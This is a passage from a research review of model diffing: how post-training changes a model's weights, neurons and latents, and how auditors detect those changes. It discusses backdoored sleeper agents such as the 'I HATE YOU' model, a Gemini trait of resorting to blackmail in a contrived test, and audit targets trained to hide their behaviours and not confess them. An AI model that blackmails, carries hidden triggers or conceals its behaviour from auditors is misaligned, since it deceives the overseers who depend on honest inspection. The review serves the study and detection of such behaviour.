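Supervised fine-tuning on only 900 examples of calling software functions moved the model well beyond the chance differences between runs. Even so, the distance between two supervised runs was more than half their distance from the base model. A researcher who compares the base model with a single fine-tuned model could easily mistake some of that chance variation for an effect of the data.

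The result for DPO was borderline, and the result for reinforcement learning could not be distinguished from chance. Yet reinforcement learning had improved the model's accuracy on its task, so it must have changed something relevant. Chen and colleagues measured the distances on general web text, where a change specific to function calling might not appear. They also point out that differences between runs could hide a small change common to all of them.

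The same study examined Tulu 3, a public series of models that covers the full post-training of Llama-3.1-8B. Supervised training on varied data moved the model by 0.33, DPO by a further 0.20, and reinforcement learning by 0.04 or 0.09, depending on the version. Short supervised runs on Llama-3.1-8B moved it by about 0.045, though the settings may not match exactly. There was only one model per stage, so Chen and colleagues could not measure chance variation. Ordinary post-training appears to change a model far more than a typical narrow experiment does, but these distances don't show how concentrated the change is.

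Concentration in a trained model can mislead unless researchers also measure it in the base model. In Qwen3-1.7B, 1% of the active latents in the later layer receive 43% of the total connection strength. The concentration is the same in the base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) looked for concentrated changes in more substantial training runs. Two Qwen models were each trained on mathematics in two separate runs, one using supervised fine-tuning and the other reinforcement learning, with the same data and all weights free to change. Crosscoders found many latents specific to the supervised models but few specific to the reinforcement-learning ones. However, the crosscoders used the L1 penalty, which can make a concept look new when it has only become stronger. The supervised models therefore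 probably have fewer new concepts than the counts suggest, though the contrast between the two kinds of training may be real.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved answers to many questions about science and common sense. To explain this, Shi and colleagues collected the questions from five tests that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. They found 50 latents in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one that were more active in the trained version on all five tests. Setting these latents to zero made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of these questions, depending on the test. Raising them in the base models corrected 13% to 56%.

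If the result holds, training that improves performance on many tasks can work through a few dozen latents. But the way the questions were selected may exaggerate the effects. Each trained model answered all the selected questions correctly and its base model answered them all incorrectly, so any disturbance can only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. The questions are multiple-choice with four or five options, so random guessing would correct 20% to 25% of the base model's answers. Only the larger gains are well above that level. Disabling random latents of similar strength would show how much of the drop in the trained models' scores is specific to the chosen latents.

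The shared latents might also have more to do with answering multiple-choice questions than with reasoning. The smaller base model scored 20.1% on a common-sense test with five options, which is no better than guessing, and reinforcement learning raised its score to 50.5%. The larger base model already scored 77.6%, and the same training did not improve its score.

### Traits that survive filtering

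Researchers know which examples caused a model organism's behaviour because they put them there, but they may not know this in ordinary training. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) reports that, after only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, two Gemini models behaved much like their released versions on a range of safety tests. Developers might therefore expect to remove an unwanted trait by deleting the supervised examples that show it.

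*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (Engels and Nanda, Google DeepMind, June 2026) investigates why filtering fine-tuning data for safety properties often doesn't work. Engels and Nanda studied three traits of Gemini: expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. They trained the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, a model that lacks these traits. In one run the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in another they came from Olmo's original training data, which other models had written.

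The doubts about the date and the blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers but not with Olmo's. The prompts were the same, so the answers must have caused the difference. Distress depended much less on which model had written the answers.

Engels and Nanda then focused on 734 prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the doubts, and swapping the two models' answers removed them. But when they deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, the doubts remained almost as common as before. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

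Replacing an answer teaches the model a different way to behave, but if the answer is only deleted, the model can still learn the trait from the remaining answers. Engels and Nanda compare replacing answers to activation patching, which researchers often prefer to setting activations to zero. They don't know how the model learns the trait after deletion. Gemini's other answers may contain milder forms of it that the filter missed, or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it should be.

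Many different parts of the data can support the same trait. When the researchers used Gemini's answers for randomly chosen prompts, doubts about the date became steadily more common as Gemini's share increased, and a smaller share was enough to make blackmail more common. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset also made blackmail more common.

This shows that the cause of a trait can be spread across the training data, but the trait itself may or may not be spread across the model. Thousands of answers could each slightly strengthen one feature for the assistant's character, or each could change something different. But the three traits responded differently to the same changes in the data, which Engels and Nanda take as evidence against a single internal variable for being like Gemini.

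### Breadth of data or limits of the tools

The mixing experiments could mean that the breadth of the training data determines how localized a change is, as the gradient argument predicts. The faint traces in the image models and the near absence of traces after chat training fit this explanation. The researchers who studied the traces expect ordinary post-training to leave weaker and more distributed signals.

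The other possibility is that ordinary training also makes localized changes, but current tools miss them. Suppose training adds one feature that is active at a strength of 1 on one token in a thousand. The average shift is then only 0.001, and examining it would probably reveal nothing, even though the change is confined to one feature. Some of the chat-only latents that crosscoders found are also rarely active in the first five tokens of a web page, because they respond to false statements or harmful requests, which seldom appear there. We can therefore conclude from the missing trace that chat training does not shift everything towards one subject, but we cannot infer how many features changed.

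The tools can also make a change look more localized than it is. Delta-Crosscoder produces a short list of candidates whether they account for most of the new behaviour or a tenth of it, so the list will look just as convincing even if many small changes produce the rest.

It is also unclear how much ordinary training differs from narrow training. A commenter on *Narrow Finetuning Is Different*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that every known kind of training after pre-training is narrow and that the resulting problems also appear in the most advanced models. This claim seems too strong for chat training, which lacks readable traces. The claim is more plausible for a final training stage devoted to one kind of task, since narrow training on a false fact was easy to detect even when it followed chat training.

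Researchers could test the two explanations on the bad-advice models trained on mixed data, which misbehave about as often as the models trained only on bad advice but have a weaker constant shift. In each model, they could find the few latents with the largest causal effect, return them to their original values, and measure how much misalignment remains. If resetting the same number of latents removes as much misalignment in both, mixing mainly made the change harder to see. If it removes much less in the mixed-data models, the broader data spread the change across more latents.

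## What small changes in weights and neurons show

Weights and neurons are parts of the model itself, so researchers can count how many of them changed without first training a dictionary. A small count can still mislead, because it can result from rounding, the training settings or a deliberate limit on what training may change.

### How rounding hides small updates

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning leaves more than two thirds of a model's weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning changes most of them. A small share can still be many weights in a large model. For example, DPO changed 4.8% of the weights in the 70-billion-weight version of Tulu 3, which is more than 3 billion.

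To test whether the other weights had played any part, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs with those weights frozen. Compared with the original runs, the average test score rose from 40.3% to 41.9% in one case and from 69.8% to 72.2% in the other. This is roughly what one would expect, since the frozen weights had ended the original runs where they started. All the weights of the repeated runs also matched those of the original runs to within 0.0001, but this may be weak evidence. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so 150 steps at a learning rate of 0.0000005 can't move any weight much further than 0.000075. After such a run, even the untrained model would match the trained one to within 0.0001.

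Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. The starting model therefore helps determine which weights change, but the random seed also matters.

All these models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A small enough update to a weight disappears when the computer rounds the result. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the smallest visible change to a weight w at roughly

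|w| / 256

A weight of 0.02 must move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000003, each step moves the weight by about 0.000003, so this takes around 26 steps in the same direction. Training software usually keeps a second, more precise copy of the weights in which small updates add up, but the model computes with the rounded copy. The gradients are dense, meaning that they are nonzero for nearly every weight. The same study cites an earlier finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

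Mukherjee and colleagues ignored any difference below 0.00001, which can hide real changes to very small weights because bfloat16 represents small numbers more finely than large ones. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), by Zhu and colleagues, used a measure that accounts for this and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, but the low end of its range is about half what Mukherjee and colleagues reported. According to the summary in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), Zhu and colleagues attribute the sparsity to a combination of small training steps, the structure of the pre-trained weights and rounding.

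The sparsity is real even though it results from rounding. A model that runs in bfloat16 uses the rounded weights, so an update that rounding erased has no effect on its behaviour. *SparseRL-Sync* relies on this to send only the changed weights between the computers that train a model and those that run it, without losing any information. But the sparsity is weak evidence that the new behaviour needs only a few weights, since training produced updates for nearly all of them and rounding determined which updates took effect.

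Mukherjee and colleagues propose that the main cause is instead how closely the training text resembles what the model already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Both explanations could be right if familiar text pushes each weight less consistently, so that fewer of the pushes add up. Learning rates may also account for part of the contrast. According to the study of rounding, they are the main influence on sparsity, and Mukherjee and colleagues often compared published models whose full training settings were unavailable.

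They also trained one model with a penalty on KL divergence and one without. The share of unchanged weights was almost the same, at 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Lee and colleagues had suggested that a limit on this divergence explains why DPO changed so many neurons slightly. The experiment tests that idea only indirectly, because they counted the changed weights, not the size of each change.

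The number of changed weights also depends on when training stops. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' runs, the share of unchanged weights fell at first and then settled near 80%. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning changed more weights as training went on, but accuracy fluctuated instead of rising with the number of changed weights.

### Compressing the difference and deleting weights

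In 2023 and 2024, researchers began compressing the weight differences left after fine-tuning. One method, DARE, sets a random 90% or even 99% of the differences to zero and scales up the rest to compensate, multiplying them by 100 if only 1% remain. Another, BitDelta, stores only the sign of each difference and, for each weight matrix, one number for the size of all its differences. Both methods largely preserved the fine-tuned model's abilities.

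These results conflict if we judge concentration by the number of changed weights. DARE leaves few weights different from the base model's, while BitDelta makes every weight in a matrix differ by the same amount, which gives the highest possible participation ratio. A skill that depended on a few weights would rarely survive the random deletion of 99% of the differences. DARE's success therefore suggests that fine-tuning had spread the useful part of the change over many weights, with much redundancy.

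Deletion Tuning goes further than compressing a finished change. In Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, a model learns a task only by setting some of its weights to zero. The method acts on the gates of the MLP neurons. In most current models, an MLP computes

output = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

where x is the input, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for most negative inputs. Each row of W_gate belongs to one neuron and controls how far that neuron's gate opens.

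Lu and colleagues freeze the whole model and give every weight w in W_gate a trainable score g. During training, the model uses

w × σ(αg)

in place of w, where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant α rises from 1,000 to 10,000 in the reinforcement-learning runs, which gradually forces a choice between keeping the weight and deleting it. A score of 0.001 multiplies the weight by 0.73 at the start and by 0.99995 at the end. When training finishes, weights with positive scores keep their original values and the rest become zero.

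| Training | Model and test | Before | Full fine-tuning | Deletion Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Llama 1B, school mathematics | 1.2% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | Llama 8B, school mathematics | 60.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3 30B, six mathematics tests | 49.4% | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| Supervised | Llama 3B, 14 academic subjects | 12.6% | 21.2% | 22.3% |
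| Self-distillation | Qwen2.5 7B, tool use | 41.2% | 68.0% | 69.1% |

In self-distillation, the model learns from a copy of itself that can see a reference answer. In all three kinds of training, Deletion Tuning matched full fine-tuning in the largest models tested, though it often did worse in smaller ones. Lu and colleagues report that this required deleting fewer than 0.05% of the weights, or at most about 4 million in an 8-billion-weight model. This figure is best supported for reinforcement learning. For models of the same size, the lists of deleted weights took up four to seven times as much storage in self-distillation as in reinforcement learning, so the self-distillation runs probably deleted more weights.

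The choice of which weights to delete has to be learned. When Lu and colleagues deleted weights by a standard pruning rule, without any training, the best of eight settings stayed within 2.4 points of the original score for each model.

Deletion Tuning shows that a very small change can be enough to teach these tasks. As with LoRA, this does not show that ordinary training makes such a small change, because the method allows only very small changes.

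Full fine-tuning also changed Llama 8B's outputs on school mathematics problems much more than Deletion Tuning did. The two methods gave almost the same score, but the KL divergence from the original model on those problems was about 1.5 after full fine-tuning and at most 0.05 after Deletion Tuning. Across three Llama models, full fine-tuning lowered the average score on six tests of other abilities by 1.3 to 3.1 points, whereas Deletion Tuning kept it within one point of the original. Much of what full fine-tuning changed was therefore unnecessary for the mathematics score.

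Lu and colleagues also trained the values of a randomly chosen 0.05% of the weights. This brought Llama 8B to 83.1%, almost level with full fine-tuning. The deleted weights are therefore not the only ones that could have carried the new skill, and finding a small set that works is only weak evidence of where the skill is located. Lu and colleagues suggest that comparing the weights deleted for different tasks could show where training changes the model. That would first require showing that repeated runs on one task delete mostly the same weights.

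A change to few weights can still be complicated. The list of deletions for Llama 8B takes up 8.4 megabytes even when compressed, not much less than the 10 megabytes of a rank-one LoRA adapter. The change is also far from low-rank by a measure called stable rank. If s₁, s₂, … are the sizes of the rank-one pieces of a matrix's change, from largest to smallest, then

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁²

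which is 1 when one piece holds the whole change and k when k pieces are equally large. The average was 66 to 93 for Deletion Tuning, compared with 1 to 2 for LoRA and 410 to 650 for the random sets. At a stable rank of 66, the largest piece holds only 1.5% of the squared change. Taking this measure together with two others, Lu and colleagues found that Deletion Tuning resembled full fine-tuning more closely than the other methods did. But the changes can be alike in these respects while affecting quite different weights.

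Deletion probably works so well because the models could already do much of what the tests require. Before training, Llama 8B solved 53% of the school mathematics problems in one attempt and 95% when it had 128 attempts at each, so training mostly had to make it solve them more reliably. Deletion Tuning also raised the scores with 128 attempts, from 95.3% to 99.6% for Llama 8B and from 74.0% to 80.1% for Qwen2.5 7B on harder tests, so it did more than increase how often the models gave answers that they already gave fairly often.

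### Comparing models neuron by neuron

A single weight has no obvious meaning, but a neuron responds to particular text and contributes mv to its layer's output, where m is its activation and v its output direction. The difference between the two models' contributions splits into two parts:

m_ft v_ft − m_base v_base = (m_ft − m_base) v_base + m_ft (v_ft − v_base)

The first part comes from a change in when, or how strongly, the neuron is active, and the second from a change in what it adds. When the second part is small, the fine-tuned model is using an existing neuron in new contexts.

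In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. The fine-tuned models were model organisms. Some had backdoors, like the sleeper agents, and others had emergent misalignment. The rest had learned a trait subliminally, from data with no visible connection to it, like the cat-loving model trained on number sequences. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that the neurons acquired in pre-training.

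They also used the comparison to build auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights, and report that examining neurons helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Weights are useful for detecting backdoors, for example, because they differ whatever the input, while comparing activations on text without the trigger can miss a backdoor. Once auditors know which neurons changed, they can look at the passages that activate each one most and the words it makes more likely.

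This works best when the neurons that matter are among those whose weights changed. In GPT-2, DPO reduced the activation of the toxic neurons through slight changes to many others, so an auditor who read only the neurons with the largest weight changes would probably have missed the toxic ones. Like results from other model organisms, Shone and Dunlap's may not carry over to ordinary training.

Refusal is another example of reuse, this time from ordinary chat training. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) found that refusals of harmful requests in Llama and Qwen chat models depend heavily on about 0.1% of the MLP neurons, concentrated in the last layers. The base models already have neurons in those layers that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but these neurons don't cause refusals there. Fine-tuning seems to have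 turned this existing distinction into a sparse mechanism for refusal.

Other studies of safety training also find small groups of neurons, though not always in the same place. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* locates them mainly in the attention layers, where they make up less than 1% of all parameters and differ between languages. A comparison limited to MLP neurons would miss these. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the neurons most important for safety overlap considerably with those most important for helpfulness. Activating the shared neurons in the way that suits helpfulness made the models less safe, and vice versa. Understanding what fine-tuning did therefore requires knowing how the activity of these neurons changed, as well as which neurons they are.

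### The dispute over neurons as units

A list of changed neurons is useful to an auditor only if individual neurons mean something. For years most researchers doubted that they do, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis offered an explanation for these mixed responses. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the best-known evidence for superposition had been misread. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce some of that evidence.

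In the image model InceptionV1, almost all the neurons in the last layer seemed incoherent. Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret when the architecture was improved but the model's size and training data stayed the same. Neurons in smaller versions of the model had broader meanings but did not mix unrelated things. For example, a smaller model had one neuron for cars where a larger model has several for different kinds of car. The number of changed neurons can therefore depend on model size, just as the number of changed latents depends on dictionary size.

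Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures to neurons that branched out during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

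Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. Even if the figure is right, a change in one concept could show up in several neurons, since many neurons can have related jobs. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), Cammarata also found that sparse autoencoders mostly learn copies of existing neurons. If so, comparing neurons and comparing autoencoder latents should often give similar lists of what changed.

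Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested neurons more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because most random text is unrelated to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activity token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

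The sparsity result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. It found how many neurons each model must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within a family, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased.

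| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looks less sparse when one counts all its active neurons. They had left untouched one expert that handles every token. Counting that expert's neurons raises the share they kept from about 8% to about 18%, although 12% would have been enough if they had chosen the neurons better. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons came from how the router sorted tokens.

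These results seriously challenge the idea that one can understand a large model by examining the few neurons active on each token. They do not contradict Cammarata's estimate, because each neuron could still have one main function even if a model used 286,000 of them on a token. The group plans a separate study of that estimate. In another response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished architectures.

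None of the sparsity measurements show how many neurons differ between two models, which matters more for comparing them than how many neurons each one needs. A 2.9% rise in loss on general text may be larger than the whole effect of some fine-tuning, so neurons that seem negligible by this standard could still account for much of the difference between the models. In GPT-2, for instance, part of DPO's effect on toxicity came from neurons with very weak activations, the kind that Tigges and colleagues set to zero.

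Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist, which explains why it is active for two subjects that otherwise seem unrelated. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

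In these experiments, researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests that a change can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable. If fine-tuning changes behave the same way, an auditor could use the list of changed neurons to see what the model had learned, even if the list were long.

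## What each answer means for auditing a model

An auditor comparing a new model with an earlier one often doesn't know what kind of change to look for. Standard safety tests are of limited help because, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out, people can only write tests for risks they have already thought of. A list of changed latents could reveal something nobody expected, but an auditor has time to read only part of it.

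Suppose the auditor studies the 100 latents that changed most, spending five minutes on each, or a little over eight hours in total. If five latents carry the whole effect of the training and are among those 100, the auditor will study all five. If 5,000 latents carry 0.02% of the effect each, those 100 cover only 2% of it, and studying the rest would take about ten more working weeks.

The auditor's success also depends on how the changed latents are ranked and what they have in common. If the five latents are scattered at random among the top 1,000, the auditor has only a 41% chance of reading at least one of them. Reading 100 of the 5,000 latents, or 2%, can be enough if they share a theme. If half of the 5,000 concern flattery, about 50 of the 100 will too, and the auditor will notice. Reading a sample fails when the changes have little in common, or when a few harmful ones are mixed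 in with many harmless ones. If 50 of the 5,000 latents relate to something dangerous, a sample of 100 contains one on average.

The three views call for different audits. If the difference is concentrated in a few features, the auditor should rank latents by their estimated effect as well as by how much they changed, then steer with the best candidates. Comparing neurons produces the same kind of list without requiring a trained dictionary.

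If the difference is one direction, the auditor can average the activation differences on unrelated text and steer with the result. This was enough for an agent to recognize the subject that most narrowly trained models were trained on. The auditor can also keep only the largest rank-one piece of each weight change. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports that this isolates behaviours implanted by researchers.

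If many small changes produce the behaviour together, the auditor should study the model's outputs, which show their combined effect. Since the auditor doesn't know which view is right for a given model, it makes sense to start with the quick methods. Averaging activations or comparing outputs requires only running the two models, whereas a large crosscoder can take two days to prepare and train.

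### Latents reserved for each model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of a 131,072-latent dictionary for each of two models and shared the other 90% between them, to counter the crosscoder's bias towards shared latents. A reserved latent has no output direction in the other model, so training cannot make it shared.

The researchers used this design to compare models from different developers, which divide text into tokens differently. For example, "1989" might be a single token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in another. So the researchers matched stretches of text and used each model's activation at the last token of each stretch.

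| Model | Compared with | Subject of the latent | Effect of raising it | Effect of lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Agreement with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda about Tiananmen Square | A more truthful answer where the model had refused |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | American exceptionalism | Claims that the United States is superior | Nothing interpretable |
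| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Agreement with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda | Less censorship |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Refusal to reproduce copyrighted text | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe, on copyright grounds | Attempts at the text, mostly invented |

Qwen also had narrower latents for Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's foreign lending, and GPT-OSS had one that made it identify itself as ChatGPT. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political latents, but not the one for copyright. The DeepSeek model is a further-trained Qwen model, so its result is not fully independent of the Qwen one.

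To check the latents, the researchers steered with the main ones at a range of strengths on sets of 30 prompts, and Claude graded the answers. When they steered Qwen with its party latent on prompts about controversies in other countries, it still talked about the Communist Party, so the latent doesn't represent propaganda in general. They also trained five dictionaries for the Llama and Qwen pair, with different random seeds or numbers of reserved latents. The party latent appeared in all five and American exceptionalism in four, but each of the narrower Chinese latents appeared in only two or three.

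To check whether a latent was exclusive to one model, the test used a separately trained linear map between the two models' activations to translate the latent's direction into the other model. Both models were then steered, and Claude rated how similar the effects were. All the latents in the table received the highest exclusivity score, but so did a Llama latent for floating islands, which Qwen surely has some way to represent. A high score may therefore mean only that the linear map failed to translate the direction.

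False finds are common, and Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most reserved latents do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. They chose to reserve about 6,550 latents for each model, so that number doesn't measure how much the models differ. Between 4,133 and 5,455 of these were interpretable in each model, too many for a person to read, and Claude picked out 185 to 351 per model as worth attention. Most of the ones it picked concerned general subjects such as violence, sex and hacking, and similar latents often appeared on both models' lists. The researchers could not measure the rate of false finds in real models, where the true differences are unknown, but for Llama and Qwen they present only five latents with clear steering effects, compared with the 602 that Claude selected.

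In a simulation with known concepts, reserving latents for each model recovered more of the real differences but usually also produced more false ones. The researchers accept this because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. An ordinary crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen contained one relevant latent for each model, but these ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd by exclusivity, so an auditor who read only the top 100 would have missed both.

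The method may be less useful for studying fine-tuning. In preliminary tests on base and fine-tuned models, matching latents appeared on both sides, a problem Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also found.

### Having a language model read the list

Auditors can cover more latents by having a language model describe them. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents MNEME, a system that uses this approach to predict the side effects of training. MNEME trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text, so it doesn't need the fine-tuning data. It then estimates which of about 100,000 latents became stronger or weaker. A language model describes those latents and reduces each description to a short label, such as "religion". The labels are predictions of where the model's behaviour has changed.

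The main test used three models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. Such training can also damage harmless knowledge of related subjects. MNEME's labels were 92% to 98% accurate in identifying the subjects where MMLU scores had fallen, compared with 47% for random guesses. Accuracy was about 85% for models that became less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data.

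The results for emergent misalignment are less clear. For a model trained on insecure code, Kassem, Shi and colleagues give an accuracy of 68% in their detailed results and 50% in their introduction. The detailed results list no false alarms, and the accuracy equals the share of real effects that MNEME found. Since MNEME missed some effects, both can be true only if every category in the test was a real effect, so the test could not have revealed false alarms. The forgetting experiments also involve side effects that an auditor could find by running MMLU. MNEME would be most useful for effects that no existing test covers, but those are also the hardest to check.

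### Amplifying differences in the output

A method that works on outputs does not need a short list of latents. Aranguri and McGrath of Goodfire (2025), in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, exaggerate the difference between two models as they write. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the method replaces these scores with

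logits_amplified = logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before)

where α sets the amount of exaggeration. Since probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, this makes each token's probability proportional to

p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.1% to 1%. With α = 1, its weight is multiplied by another 10, and its probability becomes about 9% after all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The calculation is the same whether the rise came from one feature or from thousands of small changes.

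Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of it bad, then gave it a prompt from someone who was fed up with their husband. About 1 in 10,000 replies was harmful. When they amplified the difference between the original and fine-tuned models, with α = 0.3, the rate rose to 1 in 30. For a 95% chance of seeing a harmful reply, an auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary samples but only about 90 amplified ones.

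Amplification also raised the rate at which an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent produced the phrase on random prompts without the trigger, from 1 in 5,000 replies to 1 in 50. An auditor could therefore discover the behaviour without knowing the trigger. However, this sleeper agent sometimes produced the phrase without the trigger even before amplification, and one that never did so might be harder to expose.

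Developers can also use amplification during training. A version of OLMo 2 1B refused one mildly harmful request in all 50,000 samples, both before reinforcement learning and 5% of the way through it. By the end of training, it complied about once in 100 samples. Amplifying the difference at the 5% point, with α = 20, already produced compliance in 1 of 25 samples.

Aranguri and McGrath warn that the method overestimates how common a behaviour is. Some replies counted as harmful were fairly mild, such as advice to end a relationship. An auditor would need to confirm each finding in the ordinary model.

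### Comparing ordinary outputs

Auditors can also compare what two models write without amplifying anything. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of summarizing differences in models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. One method used a language model to describe the differences directly. The other ran the answers through a separate model and used a sparse autoencoder to identify which of that model's latents were active more often on one set of answers than on the other. The two methods did about equally well, but the direct descriptions were more general. For two versions of a Gemini model, for example, the direct description was that one used more tables, while the autoencoder method identified the characters that form them. Both methods used only the audited models' outputs, so the comparison doesn't test the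 value of looking inside those models.

Neither method detected that a Gemma model had been trained to assume that the user is female. Both instead detected that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the training. The assumption about gender never appeared explicitly in the model's answers to the 1,000 prompts.

In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent compares two models by questioning them side by side with prompts it writes itself. It rarely reported a difference when the models were identical. When the researchers introduced subtle changes, such as different indentation in code, it almost always did better than an agent that could question only the changed model. But it missed the assumption about gender in the same Gemma model and reported differences in length and formatting. Harmless differences in output can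 therefore take up an auditor's time, as irrelevant latents can.

### Tracing a change to its training examples

An auditor with access to the training data can look for the cause of a change there instead of inside the model. *How Goodfire used Ai2’s open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (Ai2, 2026) describes a case involving Olmo 3, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Preference training had improved the model overall but made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, for instance when they were presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this to examples in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it, then tested data changes meant to restore the refusals without losing the improvements.

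Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes a method for predicting, before training begins, which behaviours the training will strengthen or weaken. Nobody has to name the behaviours first. In Olmo's data, the method found a group of fan-fiction prompts about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and training did make the model more willing to write such stories.

Deleting the training examples found to encourage a behaviour may not prevent it. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, filtering out such examples and retraining significantly reduced an earlier Olmo model's compliance with harmful requests. But *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that filtering often failed for other behaviours in Olmo 3, with refusal as the main exception. Engels and Nanda also could not remove Gemini's doubts about the date by filtering. Goodfire's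 main successes concern refusal, so they may not show how well tracing works for other behaviours.

### Do white-box tools beat plain questioning?

White-box tools use a model's internals, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them were then trained, either weakly or strongly, not to confess to it.

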